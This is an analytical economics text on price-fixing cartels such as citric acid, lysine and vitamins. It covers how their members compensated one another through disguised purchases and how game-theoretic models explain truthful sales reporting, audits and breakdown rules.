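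Even if Takeda had compensated the other producers for its entire excess, they would still have been well short of their quotas. If the 1992 quotas followed the producers' 1990 market shares, Takeda's excess was only about a quarter of the others' combined shortfall. The rest of the shortfall arose because the market was smaller than the producers had planned for. If the producers had measured Takeda's excess against its allotted share of actual sales, instead of its planned tonnage, the excess would have been almost twice as large. This gave Takeda a reason to prefer tonnage quotas and the others a reason to prefer market-share quotas.

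The vitamin C dispute then turned to future quotas. In May 1993 the three European producers proposed that every member cut its quota by 5 percent, because Chinese producers were taking their customers. Takeda refused, and the Europeans settled on cuts of 2.5 percent for themselves and 2.2 percent for Takeda. In August the Europeans again proposed 5 percent. According to BASF, they threatened to leave the cartel unless Takeda reduced its sales, and Takeda gave in. Takeda's notes of the August meeting record no agreement, but its minutes from November confirm that the producers had set new quotas. The decision's account of vitamin C mentions no purchase by Takeda to compensate the others for 1992.

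A member could also ask for help when no member had exceeded its quota. In November 1992 Hoffmann-La Roche told Takeda that BASF was 50 tons behind its vitamin B1 target and asked whether Takeda could help. All three firms had missed their targets because of Chinese competition, and compensation between members could not make up for customers they had all lost to outsiders. Takeda replied that Hoffmann-La Roche should provide any help itself, since it was involved in BASF's sales.

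### Other cartels with compensation

In the cartel for choline chloride, a feed additive, Akzo Nobel could claim 35 percent of the market, UCB 28 percent and BASF 15 percent. Harrington and Skrzypacz quote the Commission's finding that the producers accepted the principle of compensation for exceeding these shares. This is weaker evidence than the citric acid purchases, because the producers could have accepted the principle without ever paying compensation.

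In 1996, senior executives of the companies that produced monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical, discussed whether any member of their cartel owed compensation. According to Levenstein and Suslow, if they decided that one did, more junior representatives would settle the details at a later meeting. The chairman of the citric acid cartel had similarly insisted on the principle of compensation and left ADM and Haarmann & Reimer to work out the tonnage.

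The organic peroxides producers had a written contract from 1971 to preserve their market shares. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003) notes that their more specific agreements also contained "mechanisms of mutual control and compensation."

### Payments that looked like ordinary trade

A secret cartel would have had trouble using the steel agreement's system of fines. If one chemical company pays another millions of dollars and receives nothing, its accountants and tax inspectors will want to know why. A purchase is easier to explain, because it comes with an invoice and a delivery, and producers of the same chemical often buy from one another.

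The citric acid producers swapped product and occasionally bought it from each other for legitimate reasons. This trade hid the compensation so well that the European Commission could not exactly match the producers' sales to one another with their differences from quota. Vitamin producers also had legitimate reasons to trade. BASF stopped making vitamin B1 in 1989 and bought it from Hoffmann-La Roche. When a fire damaged Rhône-Poulenc's vitamin E plant in December 1990, both firms supplied Rhône-Poulenc until it could produce again. An outsider who saw an invoice for vitamin E between these firms could not have told whether the sale was compensation.

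The producers also used purchases to share other costs. In 1993 Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF were worried that Coors, an American producer outside their cartel, would export its surplus vitamin B2. Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to buy 115 tons from Coors, half of Coors's capacity, and BASF agreed to buy 43 of those tons from Hoffmann-La Roche. This split the purchase in about the same 62 to 38 proportion as their quotas.

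The Commission's accounts of the compensating purchases in citric acid and vitamins give dates and some tonnages but no prices, so we can't calculate how much the buyers paid. At the 2.70 marks a kilogram that the citric acid producers had agreed for Europe from August 1991, the 7,000 tons Haarmann & Reimer bought from ADM would have cost 18.9 million marks. Its loss would have been much smaller, because it could sell the acid or avoid making the same amount itself, and it lost nothing if the price equalled its own production cost.

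### When cheating pays

A buy-in makes undercutting unprofitable if the firm buys at the cartel's price and reports all its sales. Suppose the cartel's price is $1.20 a unit and each unit costs $0.80 to make. A firm that secretly offers $1.15 and exceeds its quota earns $0.35 on each extra unit. It must then buy an equal number of units from the other members at $1.20. Each purchased unit replaces one that the firm would have made for $0.80, so the purchase costs it $0.40 net. The firm therefore loses $0.05 on each extra unit, which is the size of its discount, and this loss would be the same at any production cost.

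If the firm hides half of its excess, it still earns $0.35 on each extra unit but has to buy only half as many units from the others. The purchases now cost an average of $0.20 per extra unit, so it gains $0.15 per unit by cheating.

| Share of the excess that the firm reports | Profit per extra unit | Cost of purchases per extra unit | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.35 | $0.40 | −$0.05 |
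| Seven-eighths | $0.35 | $0.35 | $0.00 |
| Half | $0.35 | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| None | $0.35 | $0.00 | $0.35 |

In this example, a firm needs to hide only a little more than an eighth of its excess for cheating to be profitable. A lower purchase price makes cheating more profitable. If the members let the firm buy at $1.00, each purchase costs it only $0.20 net, and it gains $0.15 a unit even if it reports everything. The example leaves out the delay before payment, which would also make cheating more profitable, and any discount that the firm's existing customers demand, which would make it less profitable.

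Compensation therefore deters undercutting but gives firms a reason to underreport their sales. A firm over its quota saves $0.40 for each unit it hides, even if it exceeded the quota by accident. A firm under its quota gains just as much for each unit it hides, because the others then have to buy one more unit from it. Without compensation, a false report would at most have saved these firms from complaints or retaliation. Harrington and Skrzypacz built their model to explain why members might report truthfully anyway.

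Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the auditors. If the example's figures were dollars per pound, this would have saved the company about $3.1 million, provided all of the hidden tonnage was above quota. The $0.80 cost is invented, but $1.20 was the price the lysine producers had hoped to reach by the end of 1992.

Takeda also seems to have underreported its vitamin B2 sales. According to the decision on EUR-Lex, Hoffmann-La Roche claimed that Takeda had understated them by up to 20 percent. Hoffmann-La Roche had reasons to blame others, but Takeda's own memo of a meeting in March 1995 supports the claim. The other producers had added about 500 tons of exports from Japan to about 80 tons of sales there and concluded that Takeda was selling 580 tons, when its maximum was 420. They had also looked at its imports of raw materials. Takeda's representatives said only that they were "not in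 a position to comment on quantities." The company later said that it could not reduce its sales.

The citric acid producers could compare their reports with their trade association's total, much as the zinc phosphate producers could. According to the European Commission, the Swiss auditors examined the anonymous figures that producers sent to the association. A firm that gave the same false figure to the cartel and the association would therefore still have had to get it past the auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz suggest that the auditors worked for the cartel directly, but according to the Commission, nobody independently audited the reports to the cartel.

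## Why a member would report its sales truthfully

Harrington and Skrzypacz's model shows when firms that care only about profit would report their sales truthfully, even though compensation gives them a reason to understate sales and nobody can check the reports.

### Prices, sales, reports and payments

The model has n firms with the same constant unit cost, c. They go through four stages every period, say a month, with no fixed end to the game. First, each firm sets a price that the others can't see. Buyers then choose among the firms, and each firm learns how much it has sold but not how much the others have. Next, all the firms report their sales simultaneously. Finally, each makes a payment to the others, which everyone can see.

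Total demand varies at random from month to month. The firms know its average, μ, and its maximum, M, but they never see the actual total. Prices don't affect the total, so a firm that cuts its price only takes customers from the other firms. Chance also affects how buyers divide among the firms, so a firm can have low sales even if nobody has undercut it.

Economists call reports like these cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't verify them when they arrive. A firm that sold 40 units can report 30, and the other members will see only the reported figure.

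If the agreement breaks down, the firms return permanently to the competitive price. How much profit a firm will give up now to avoid this depends on its discount factor, δ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's.

Suppose three firms make a product that costs 10 per unit. The competitive price is 12, and the firms want to charge 15. Demand averages 100 units a month and never exceeds 120, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each firm sells a third of the total on average, so the higher price earns it an extra 100 a month on average.

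### If everyone knew total demand

Truthful reporting is easy to achieve when all the firms know their total sales. Suppose they know that they sold exactly 100 units between them, and a firm that sold 40 reports only 35. The reports add up to 95, so everyone knows that somebody lied. The honest firms can't tell who it was, but all the firms can agree in advance to return to competition whenever the sum is wrong, so that the liar loses as much as the others do.

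The example requires a payment of 2 per reported unit. A firm that hides five units therefore saves 10, but it would lose about 9,900 in future profit if competition returned permanently. No firm lies, so the agreement never breaks down and honest reporting costs the cartel nothing.

However, the total must come from a source other than the members' own reports, and even the zinc phosphate producers' trade association only added up the figures its members sent. Harrington and Skrzypacz therefore focus on the case where demand varies and nobody sees the total.

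### A payment on every reported unit

Even if every report were true, the firms would still need a way to stop secret price cuts. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) found that the threat of a price war does not stop these cuts by itself when firms can see each other's sales but not each other's prices.

Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either of them has more than 70 percent of sales. If one firm cuts its price slightly, its chance of exceeding 70 percent rises, but its rival's chance falls by the same amount. The chance of a price war stays the same, so the threat doesn't deter the cut. The same holds for any number of firms if total demand doesn't depend on price and a small cut wins only a little business. If every buyer went to the cheapest seller, even a tiny cut would give one firm the whole market, and a price war could be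 an effective threat.

The firms therefore have to treat a member that sold a lot differently from one that sold little. In the model, each firm pays z for every unit it reports, and the other firms share the money equally. When a firm takes a unit of business from another member, it pays z. It also loses the z/(n − 1) that it would have received if the other member had made the sale. Together these come to nz/(n − 1), so the firm sets its price as if each unit cost

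c + nz/(n − 1).

In the example, the competitive price is 2 above cost, so firms will charge 15 if each unit seems to cost them 13. The payments must therefore add 3 to the cost of 10. With three firms, nz/(n − 1) is 1.5z, so z must be 2. A firm that wins a unit from another member pays 2 and gives up 1 that it would otherwise have received, for a total of 3.

Without these payments, a firm that cut its price from 15 to 14 would earn 4 on each unit instead of 5, and would need to sell only 25 percent more to break even. With them, its margin over the effective cost of 13 would fall from 2 to 1, so it would have to double its sales. A competitive firm considering a cut from 12 to 11 faces the same choice, so if that cut isn't worthwhile, the cut from 15 to 14 isn't either.

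The payments also discourage a discount to one large buyer, the kind that Stigler thought a cartel was least likely to detect. The firm owes the payment on each unit it reports, whatever price it charged, so the other members don't have to discover the discount.

The payments cancel out on average, so the firms keep the whole price increase. Suppose they sell 40, 33 and 27 units in one month. The firm that sold 40 pays 80 and receives 60, while the firm that sold 27 pays 54 and receives 73. Each firm pays a net 3 for every unit it sells above a third of the total, or receives a net 3 for every unit below it.

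The payments therefore amount to a quota with compensation. The firms could get the same result with a buy-in at a price of 13. A firm that buys a unit for 13 when it could have made it for 10 loses 3, and the seller gains 3. The lysine producers may have seen compensation in a similar way. According to a transcript that Harrington and Skrzypacz quote, Terrance Wilson of ADM said at a March 1994 meeting that if his firm could be sure of selling 67,000 tons that year, it would charge the agreed price. He said, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for."

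The example assumes that the competitive price equals cost plus a constant. In their *Online Appendix to "Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels"* (2011), Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that this holds if buyers look only at the differences between the firms' prices. If every firm's cost and price rise by 3, those differences don't change, so each firm has the same sales and margin as before. Each firm's best price therefore also rises by 3.

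### A risk of breakdown that grows as reports fall

A firm now saves 2 for every unit it hides. To remove this temptation, the scheme makes the agreement's survival depend on the total sales the firms report. After the payments, a joint random draw, such as a throw of dice, decides whether the agreement continues. If the reports add up to M, it is certain to continue. Each unit of shortfall raises the probability of breakdown by a fixed amount, k.

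Let D be the value to a firm of staying in the cartel rather than returning to competition. A firm that hides one unit saves z today but raises the probability of losing D next period by k. It does at least as well by telling the truth if

δ × k × D ≥ z.

Economists call such a condition an incentive constraint. This one also rules out larger lies, because hiding ten units saves ten times as much as hiding one and raises the risk ten times as much. The condition doesn't depend on how much the firm sold or what price it charged, so a firm that has secretly cut its price still does best to report the extra sales and pay compensation for them.

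The value of D depends on k, because honest reports also fall short of M, by M − μ on average. If G is a firm's gain in each period from the higher price, then

D = G / [1 − δ + δk(M − μ)].

In the example, G is 100 and M − μ is 20. The smallest k that keeps the firms honest is about 0.00034, and D is then 6,000. A firm that hides a unit saves 2 and expects to lose 0.99 × 0.00034 × 6,000, which is also 2. The probability of breakdown averages about 0.67 percent a month. It is zero when demand is 120 and would be about 1.35 percent if demand fell to 80. The agreement lasts a little over 12 years on average but has a one-in-three chance of ending within five.

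Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so the agreement breaks down only because demand was weak. Price wars in Green and Porter's model also happen only because of weak demand, but the threat of them deters firms from producing too much. In this model, the payments deter price cuts and the risk of breakdown deters false reports. The risk of breakdown can't also deter price cuts, because a price cut moves sales from one firm to another without changing the total.

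Harrington and Skrzypacz note that temporary price wars would also keep the firms honest, so they don't have to give up collusion forever. In the example, a year-long war would have to start about once in every 17 months of collusion, so the firms would spend roughly two-fifths of their time in price wars.

A firm could also report honestly and then refuse to pay. The others would see this at once and end the agreement, which would cost the firm 5,940 in future profit. Even a firm that had sold all 120 units would owe only 240, so it would rather pay.

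### What honest reporting costs

If the agreement never broke down, it would be worth 10,000 to each firm. The risk of breakdown reduces this to 6,000, so honest reporting costs the cartel 40 percent of its gain.

The loss arises because the firms can't tell an unreported sale from weak demand. Each missing unit must cost every firm at least 2 in expected future profit to deter lying, so honest firms also lose 2 for each unit that demand falls below 120. The average shortfall is 20 units, so each firm loses an average of 40 a month out of its gain of 100.

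The same reasoning gives a general formula. Prices rise by nz/(n − 1) and each firm sells μ/n units on average, so its gain is zμ/(n − 1) a period. Its loss from the risk of breakdown is z(M − μ). Dividing the loss by the gain gives the share that honesty costs:

(n − 1)(M − μ)/μ.

The scheme works only if this is less than 1, which is the condition Harrington and Skrzypacz derive:

μ/(M − μ) > n − 1.

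The table applies the formula to cartels of different sizes, keeping demand and prices as they are in the example.

| Number of firms | Payment per unit | Gain per firm each month | Loss from the risk of breakdown | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.40 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 6 | 2.50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

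A larger cartel divides the gain among more firms, but each firm can still save the full payment on every unit it hides. As a result, the scheme fails with six firms.

More patient firms would lose the same percentage of their gain. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agreement would break down about a tenth as often, but each breakdown would cost ten times as much. A higher target price doesn't change the percentage either, because the gain and the temptation to lie grow in proportion. At a target of 18 instead of 15, each of the three firms would gain 200 a month and lose 80 of it.

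Honest reporting costs more if firms pass on only part of a cost increase to buyers. Suppose competitive prices rise by only half as much as cost. To raise the price from 12 to 15, the payments must then add 6 to the cost of a unit instead of 3, so z is 4. The temptation to lie doubles while the gain stays at 100, and honest reporting costs 80 percent of that gain.

### Why firms don't report too much

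A firm might also overstate its sales to make breakdown less likely. In the example, reporting an extra unit costs it 2, and the lower risk of breakdown is also worth 2 to it. The firm would be indifferent between overstating and reporting truthfully, so the scheme needs something to discourage overstating.

Harrington and Skrzypacz therefore add a penalty for impossible totals. If the reports add up to more than M, somebody must have overstated, and the firms become much more likely to end the agreement. A firm that overstates can't rule out that demand was already at its maximum. Suppose the penalty is a 10 percent chance of breakdown, and the firm thinks there is a 2 percent chance that demand was 120. Overstating then lowers its expected future profit by about 12, for a benefit of at most 2. Members can also ask for invoices, which a firm doesn't have for sales it never made.

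### How predictable demand has to be

To meet the condition, average demand must be more than two-thirds of the maximum for three firms, and more than four-fifths for five. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that if every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the maximum must be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum. That limit is three times the minimum for three firms and twice the minimum for four. They think most cartels could meet this condition, because cartels usually sell commodities and firms can foresee much of the change in demand that comes from growth or the business cycle. Only unexpected changes make the reports hard to judge.

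However, a cartel can meet the condition and still lose most of its gain. If demand for three firms' products varies evenly between 60 and 120 units, the maximum is twice the minimum, which is within the limit of three. Average demand is then 90, and honest reporting costs the cartel two-thirds of its gain.

The lysine producers may have had trouble with this, since in September 1994 they still disagreed over about an eighth of that year's European sales. If demand could exceed its average by an eighth, honest reporting would cost five equal firms half their gain.

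Harrington and Skrzypacz also asked whether a different scheme could succeed where theirs fails. Their online appendix analyzes a very small market in which two firms together sell zero, one or two units a period. If two units is the most likely total, the best scheme that treats the firms alike resembles theirs in that each firm pays a fixed amount per unit and the risk of breakdown rises with each missing unit. If zero is the most likely total, no scheme that treats the firms alike and has them report every period can raise profits above the competitive level, whatever its payment rule. They could not solve the case in which one unit is most likely.

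A cartel can do much better if it knows demand will never fall below a certain level. In another example from the appendix, two firms know they will sell at least 100 units between them. They usually sell exactly 100 and occasionally many more. Each firm has a quota of 50, and if one reports selling less, the other compensates it for the shortfall. The agreement ends if the two reports add up to less than 100.

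Suppose a firm sells 60 units but reports 40 to collect compensation. If the other firm sold 40, the reports add up to only 80 and expose the lie. If demand was high and the other firm sold 70, the lie goes unnoticed, but the first firm can't know this when it reports. When the chance of exposure is large enough and the firms are patient, both report truthfully and the agreement never breaks down. A cartel can therefore handle occasional booms more easily than occasional slumps.

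### Adding an audit

The model has no auditors, but we can add one to the example with three firms. Suppose the auditor finds each hidden unit with a probability of 0.1, and the firm must then pay the other members a fine of 10 for it. Hiding a unit still saves 2, but the expected fine is 1, so the risk of breakdown only has to offset the remaining 1. Honest firms now lose 1 instead of 2 for each unit by which demand falls short. The average cost of honest reporting drops from 40 to 20 a month, or from 40 percent of the gain to 20 percent.

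An audit that misses nine in ten hidden units thus halves the cost. This works because the fine falls only on a firm that has lied, while a breakdown also hurts honest firms. The average probability of breakdown falls from 0.67 percent to 0.25 percent a month. The audit would also make collusion possible for the six firms in the table. Each would lose 30 a month out of a gain of 50.

Overstating sales also becomes less attractive. Reporting an extra unit still costs a firm 2, but the lower risk of breakdown is now worth only 1 to it.

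If the expected fine reached 2, the firms wouldn't need to put the agreement at risk when demand was weak. A fine of 20 would be enough. In theory, so would a fine of 1,000 with a detection rate of only 0.2 percent, since staying in the cartel is worth about 10,000. But fines that large would make the auditor's mistakes very expensive. A firm that felt wronged might refuse to pay, and the other members would still have to threaten to end the agreement to make it pay.

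The detection rate must also account for a firm's efforts to hide its sales. If tricks like Ajinomoto's in Thailand reduced the chance of detection from 10 percent to 2 percent, the expected fine would fall to 0.2, and honest reporting would cost 36 percent of the gain. The audit would then be nearly useless, even if the auditor checked as many documents as before.

This calculation only adds a fine to the existing scheme, and Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open how best to combine audits with self-reports. A cartel might do better by auditing only when the reported total is low, which would replace some of its price wars with audits.

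### How well the model fits real cartels

Harrington and Skrzypacz defend the assumption that price doesn't affect total demand by pointing out that lysine and citric acid make up a very small part of buyers' costs, so a higher price would hardly reduce the amount buyers use. The assumption only has to hold up to the price at which buyers would switch to a substitute, such as soybean meal for lysine. Harrington and Skrzypacz expect the scheme to survive even if total demand does respond to price, although the cartel's prices would be different.

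Competition from outside the cartel is a more serious problem. The vitamin C producers lost customers to Chinese firms, so their combined sales depended on their own prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that members could then learn something about each other's prices from total sales.

But outside competition also weakens the scheme. In the example, a member that wins a unit from an outsider pays the other members 2. The sale also raises the reported total by one unit, which lowers the risk of breakdown, a benefit worth 2 to the member. This benefit offsets the payment, so the unit effectively costs the member 10 instead of 13, which gives it more reason to cut its price.

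The firms in the model are also equal in size, but Ajinomoto's proposed lysine quota for 1992 was 12 times Cheil's. Small members are harder to keep honest. Suppose the three firms in the example normally sell 60, 30 and 10 units, and they adjust the payments so that each still receives as much as it pays on average. The smallest firm gains only 30 a month from the cartel's higher price, but the risk of breakdown would have to cost it 40 a month to deter it from lying. It would therefore underreport unless the larger firms paid it extra to stay. Cheil's claim to have misled the others would fit this, though it is weak evidence.

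The members must also know one another's costs. Chan and Zhang (2012), who propose a different scheme in *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring*, argue that a cartel can't set the right payment otherwise, because a firm's incentive to cut its price depends on its cost. If one firm secretly had a cost of 9, a payment designed for a cost of 10 would leave it wanting to charge less than 15.

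In the model, firms report and pay every period, but real cartels often waited longer, as the citric acid producers did with their compensating purchases. The delay makes little difference, because a firm that sells an extra unit still expects to pay for it. At a discount factor of 0.99 a month, a payment due in a year carries about 11 percent less weight, so the firms would have to raise the payment from 2 to about 2.26 to offset the delay.

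Harrington and Skrzypacz believe that the scheme would also work with less frequent reports, though it is less clear why a cartel would want them. They suggest that over a longer interval, payments in opposite directions cancel out, leaving smaller transfers for the authorities to notice. Good and bad months also offset each other, so demand over a longer period might have a dependable minimum, which could let the firms avoid breakdowns, as they do in the appendix's example.

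Harrington and Montero (2013) also leave this question open in *Cartel Sales Dynamics when Monitoring for Compliance is More Frequent than Punishment*. In their model, the delay between monitoring and punishment lets a firm whose costs are low early in the period sell more than usual then and make up for it by selling less later.

The weakest point is the lack of evidence for the breakdown rule. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that cartel members rarely seem to have discussed what would end their agreement. Even the written steel agreement of 1926 didn't specify what would happen if a country refused to pay its fine. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members of any cartel understand that the cartel might collapse if someone submits a report that isn't credible or refuses to pay.

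That assumption is reasonable, but the model also requires firms to sometimes end the agreement, or at least start a price war, because the total was low, even though every report was believable and everyone had paid. The known threats in citric acid and vitamin C concerned an unpaid debt and a member that sold too much. When the vitamin C producers' total fell short, they reduced their quotas instead, though Chinese competition gave them less reason to suspect one another of hiding sales.

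*Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* tested whether cartels that exchanged private information and based payments on it lasted longer, using 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. A simple comparison showed no significant relationship, but cartels that expect trouble may be the most likely to adopt such a scheme, which would hide its benefit. The study corrected for this by using language differences between the firms to predict which cartels would use the scheme. The results were then consistent with the scheme making cartels last longer. This correction is reliable only if language differences don't affect a cartel's survival in other ways, for example by making it harder for the members to settle disputes. Longer survival also wouldn't prove that members reported truthfully, or that they did so because they feared a breakdown.

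## Other explanations of what sales reports achieve

Some cartels exchanged sales reports without making members pay one another, which the payment-and-breakdown model doesn't explain. Economists have built other models in which unverified reports help a cartel, and one in which members do better when they know less about each other.

### Reports that have to match

In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) studied firms that make no payments to each other and never see each other's prices or sales. The firms can only exchange reports that nobody can check.

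Their explanation depends on how closely the firms' sales move together. An earlier version, *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (2014), describes a market with two firms in which buyers' cost of switching suppliers varies at random. If both firms charge the same price, buyers have no reason to switch, so the firms' sales stay similar. If one firm charges less, their sales stay similar when switching costs are high but diverge when they are low. A secret price cut therefore weakens the correlation between the firms' sales.

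Suppose firms A and B each have good and bad months equally often. While both charge the agreed price, they have the same kind of month 95 percent of the time. If A secretly undercuts B, B has a bad month 55 percent of the time instead of 50, and A can no longer tell from its own sales which kind of month B has had.

The firms agree to risk a price war whenever their reports differ. A firm that kept to the agreed price does best to report truthfully, because its rival almost certainly had the same kind of month. A firm that cut its price does best to guess that its rival had a bad month, but that guess is right only 55 percent of the time, so the price cut raises the chance of a mismatch from 5 percent to 45 percent.

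If the cut earns A an extra $100,000, a mismatch must cost A $250,000 in expected future profit to deter the cut. Honest firms have a mismatch in one month out of 20, so each loses an average of $12,500 a month. Without reports, B could respond only to its own bad months. The cut makes these only slightly more likely, so each would have to cost A $2 million. Half of all months are bad even when nobody cheats, so an honest A would lose an average of $1 million a month.

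B could wait for a long run of bad months instead, but Awaya and Krishna prove that no such rule brings the firms close to monopoly profits if their sales are noisy enough. They consider a firm that cuts its price permanently, whatever happens afterwards. If the cut hardly changes the rival's sales, the rival responds too slowly to make the cut unprofitable. When the firms report their sales, noise helps the cartel because a cheat finds it harder to guess what its rival will report. Profits can then come close to those of a monopoly.

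The result assumes a fixed degree of patience. As Awaya and Krishna point out, the economist Takuo Sugaya showed that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without talking, even if they observe each other poorly. Awaya and Krishna's 2019 paper, *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, extended their result from cartels to repeated games in general.

Awaya and Krishna's model explains how a cartel without compensation could benefit from monthly reports, but it fits the citric acid cartel poorly. In the model, diverging sales signal a secret price cut and put the agreement at risk. When Haarmann & Reimer's and ADM's sales diverged, the producers instead called for a compensating purchase. Awaya and Krishna also cite the sugar refiners' weekly meetings as evidence that communication helps firms monitor each other. But the refiners gave up collecting sales figures and spent their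 meetings on invoices, brokers and delivery dates, so their case is stronger evidence for the value of communication in general than for this model.

### Reports checked against later figures

In several cartels, members received reliable sales figures about a year late, from auditors, annual reports or trade statistics. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, asked why such a cartel would also want early reports that nobody could yet verify.

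The model has at least three equal firms, which don't pay each other. They normally split the market evenly. Occasionally all the buyers prefer one firm, which takes the whole market, and occasionally nobody buys anything. A firm that sells nothing therefore can't tell whether a rival has undercut it. At the end of each period, the firms learn one another's true sales for the previous period.

If the firms exchange reports, a firm that happened to take the whole market says so immediately. For the next several periods it charges more than buyers will pay, while the others keep to the agreed price and share its customers. If it lies or doesn't raise its price, the others find out from the true figures and a price war follows. Every firm can foresee this, so none of them lies and no price war happens.

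Without sales reports, a firm that wins more than its usual share of the market by chance can't tell that it has, because the same sales could be the whole of a small market or its usual share of a large one. Until the true figures arrive, the other firms can't expect it to hold back. A firm that has secretly undercut them can therefore pass for a lucky one for longer, and cheat for four periods instead of three before they are sure.

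Suppose there are three firms with a discount factor of 0.9, and a price war leaves a cheat with no later profit. Let 1 stand for the whole market's monopoly profit in one period. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns a third of this every period, which is worth 3.33. A firm that takes the whole market earns 2.71 over three periods, or 3.44 over four. Cheating therefore pays only if there are no reports. A firm could also undercut once, report the sales truthfully but attribute them to luck, and sell nothing for three periods before returning to its agreed share, but it would earn only 3.19.

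One extra period of cheating matters only to firms that are nearly indifferent between cheating and colluding. With three firms, the conditions in Spector's simplest model hold only for discount factors between about 0.88 and 0.90. The proof also requires all firms to follow the same strategy, without randomizing. The result would fail if firms could pay each other, because they could settle any imbalance once the true figures arrived.

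Several cartels behaved much as Spector's model predicts. Producers of vitamins A and E slowed their sales when ahead of quota, and the zinc phosphate producers allocated customers to a member that had fallen short. Spector notes that import statistics helped the copper plumbing tube producers check one another's reports, and that Japanese export statistics helped producers of sorbates, a group of food preservatives, do the same.

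The model also works if the firms later learn only total sales, because a false report makes the reported total wrong. This helps it fit the citric acid cartel, where the auditors checked only the figures sent to the trade association, since the model needs only an audited total. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) also examines the legal view that exchanging totals is harmless. According to Spector, members in Awaya and Krishna's model have a reason to misreport, so the cartel needs outside accountants.

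Spector's model fits the cartels less well in other respects. Spector acknowledges that real cartels apparently didn't treat a member as a cheat just because it failed to cut its sales as soon as the reports showed it was ahead. The citric acid and lysine producers also used compensating purchases, which the model rules out. The later figures weren't always reliable either, since Ajinomoto hid lysine sales from the auditors.

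### Paying for rivals' losses

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, a firm pays more when it reports higher sales, which tempts it to hide sales. Chan and Zhang keep the payments and the risk of breakdown but penalize a firm when the others report low profits, so its own sales report doesn't affect what it loses.

Suppose two equal firms, A and B, each have a profit target of 100, and A reports a profit of 90. B should then lose 10 and A should lose nothing. The firms therefore raise the risk of breakdown until it costs each of them 5 in expected future profit, and B pays A 5. B loses 10 in total, while the payment offsets A's expected loss from the added risk. A would have been no better off reporting 80 or 100.

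The penalty deters price cuts because a cheating firm has to compensate the others for what it takes from them. It could gain only by increasing the group's total profit, which the agreed prices already maximize. The penalty stops firms from lying about their costs for the same reason. In the scheme, firms report their costs before setting prices so that the cartel can give more business to whichever firm has the lowest costs that month.

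Chan and Zhang set each profit target slightly above the average. If they had set it at the profit of the best possible month, honest firms would have faced penalties nearly all the time. With the lower target, strong demand sometimes hides the effect of a price cut and the cheat escapes punishment, so the penalties in other months have to be larger. The cartel gets close to monopoly profits if the firms are patient enough and their sales rarely stray far from the average. Total demand can vary with the price, and the firms can compete on either price or output.

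In the published version (2015), Chan and Zhang describe the scheme's main features as broadly consistent with cartel practice. That is true of the compensation itself, but the lysine cartel's buy-in rule depended on how far a firm's own sales exceeded its quota. This gave Ajinomoto a reason to hide lysine sales, which it would not have had under Chan and Zhang's scheme. Their model is therefore a better description of a scheme that a cartel could have used than of the one the lysine cartel did use. The model is also somewhat fragile, because a firm that gains nothing by lying about its sales is usually no better off telling the truth.

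### Releasing information late

In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998), Matsushima and Kandori studied firms that each have different, imperfect information about what the others did. They and Olivier Compte, also in 1998, proved that such firms can get close to the highest possible profit if they exchange reports and are extremely patient. But a cheat can also learn from the reports, so the cartel has a reason to delay them.

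Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, credit Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce with showing in 1991 that late information can reduce opportunities to cheat. Suppose an honest firm's figures look suspicious in one month out of ten, a cheat's look suspicious in three out of ten, and cheating earns $1 million a month. If the cartel judges each month separately, it must penalize a firm $5 million for each suspicious month to deter cheating. An honest firm then loses an average of $500,000 a month.

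Now suppose the cartel releases figures every two months and punishes a firm only if both months look suspicious. An honest firm is punished 1 percent of the time, and a firm that cheats in one of the two months is punished 3 percent of the time. The punishment must rise to $50 million, but an honest firm's average loss falls to $250,000 a month.

The scheme works only if the firm doesn't see the first month's result before the second month is over. If it learned that the first month looked clean, it would know it was safe from punishment and would cheat in the second. Waiting longer reduces the honest firm's average loss, but every extra month makes the necessary punishment ten times larger, so only firms with a great deal to lose can wait long.

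### When members do better knowing less

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that some cartels do better if members never learn each other's individual sales, even after a delay. They consider a cartel that gives each firm a home market, where its costs are lowest, and keeps the other firms out. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, the European and North American producers agreed to leave each other's home markets.

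The result depends mainly on three conditions. A firm must notice whenever a rival enters its home market. It must be able to set the best price there without knowing anything about the other markets. And all the firms must know each other's costs, so that they can punish an invader as severely as possible. Under these conditions, figures on rivals' sales help only a firm that is planning to invade, because firms can already detect cheating and set their prices without them. Members therefore have to be at least as patient to keep the agreement going as they would without the figures, and usually more patient.

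In a version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's example with ten firms, buyers in each market purchase a quantity equal to the level of demand minus the price. Each firm can supply its home market at no cost and any other market at a cost of 1 per unit. After a weak month the home firm expects demand of 3.1 and charges 1.55, and after a strong month it expects 3.9 and charges 1.95. A firm that invades the other markets without knowing which were strong does best to charge just under 1.55 everywhere, and earns about 1.07 per market. If it knows which were strong, it can charge just under 1.95 in those markets and earn an average of 1.35 per market, 26 percent more.

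This seems to contradict Stigler's view that collusion depends on detecting price cuts, but Stigler was mainly concerned with firms that compete for the same buyers. Such a firm can't be sure why it lost a customer. If the cartel has assigned each customer to one supplier, the supplier knows when that customer buys elsewhere and learns little more from sales figures.

Models like Green and Porter's also leave out the harm that information can do to a cartel. When all the firms see the same signal and base their decisions only on shared information, a more precise signal can't hurt them, because they can agree to respond to a less precise version of it. But a cartel can't make a firm ignore what it has learned privately when the firm decides where to cheat.

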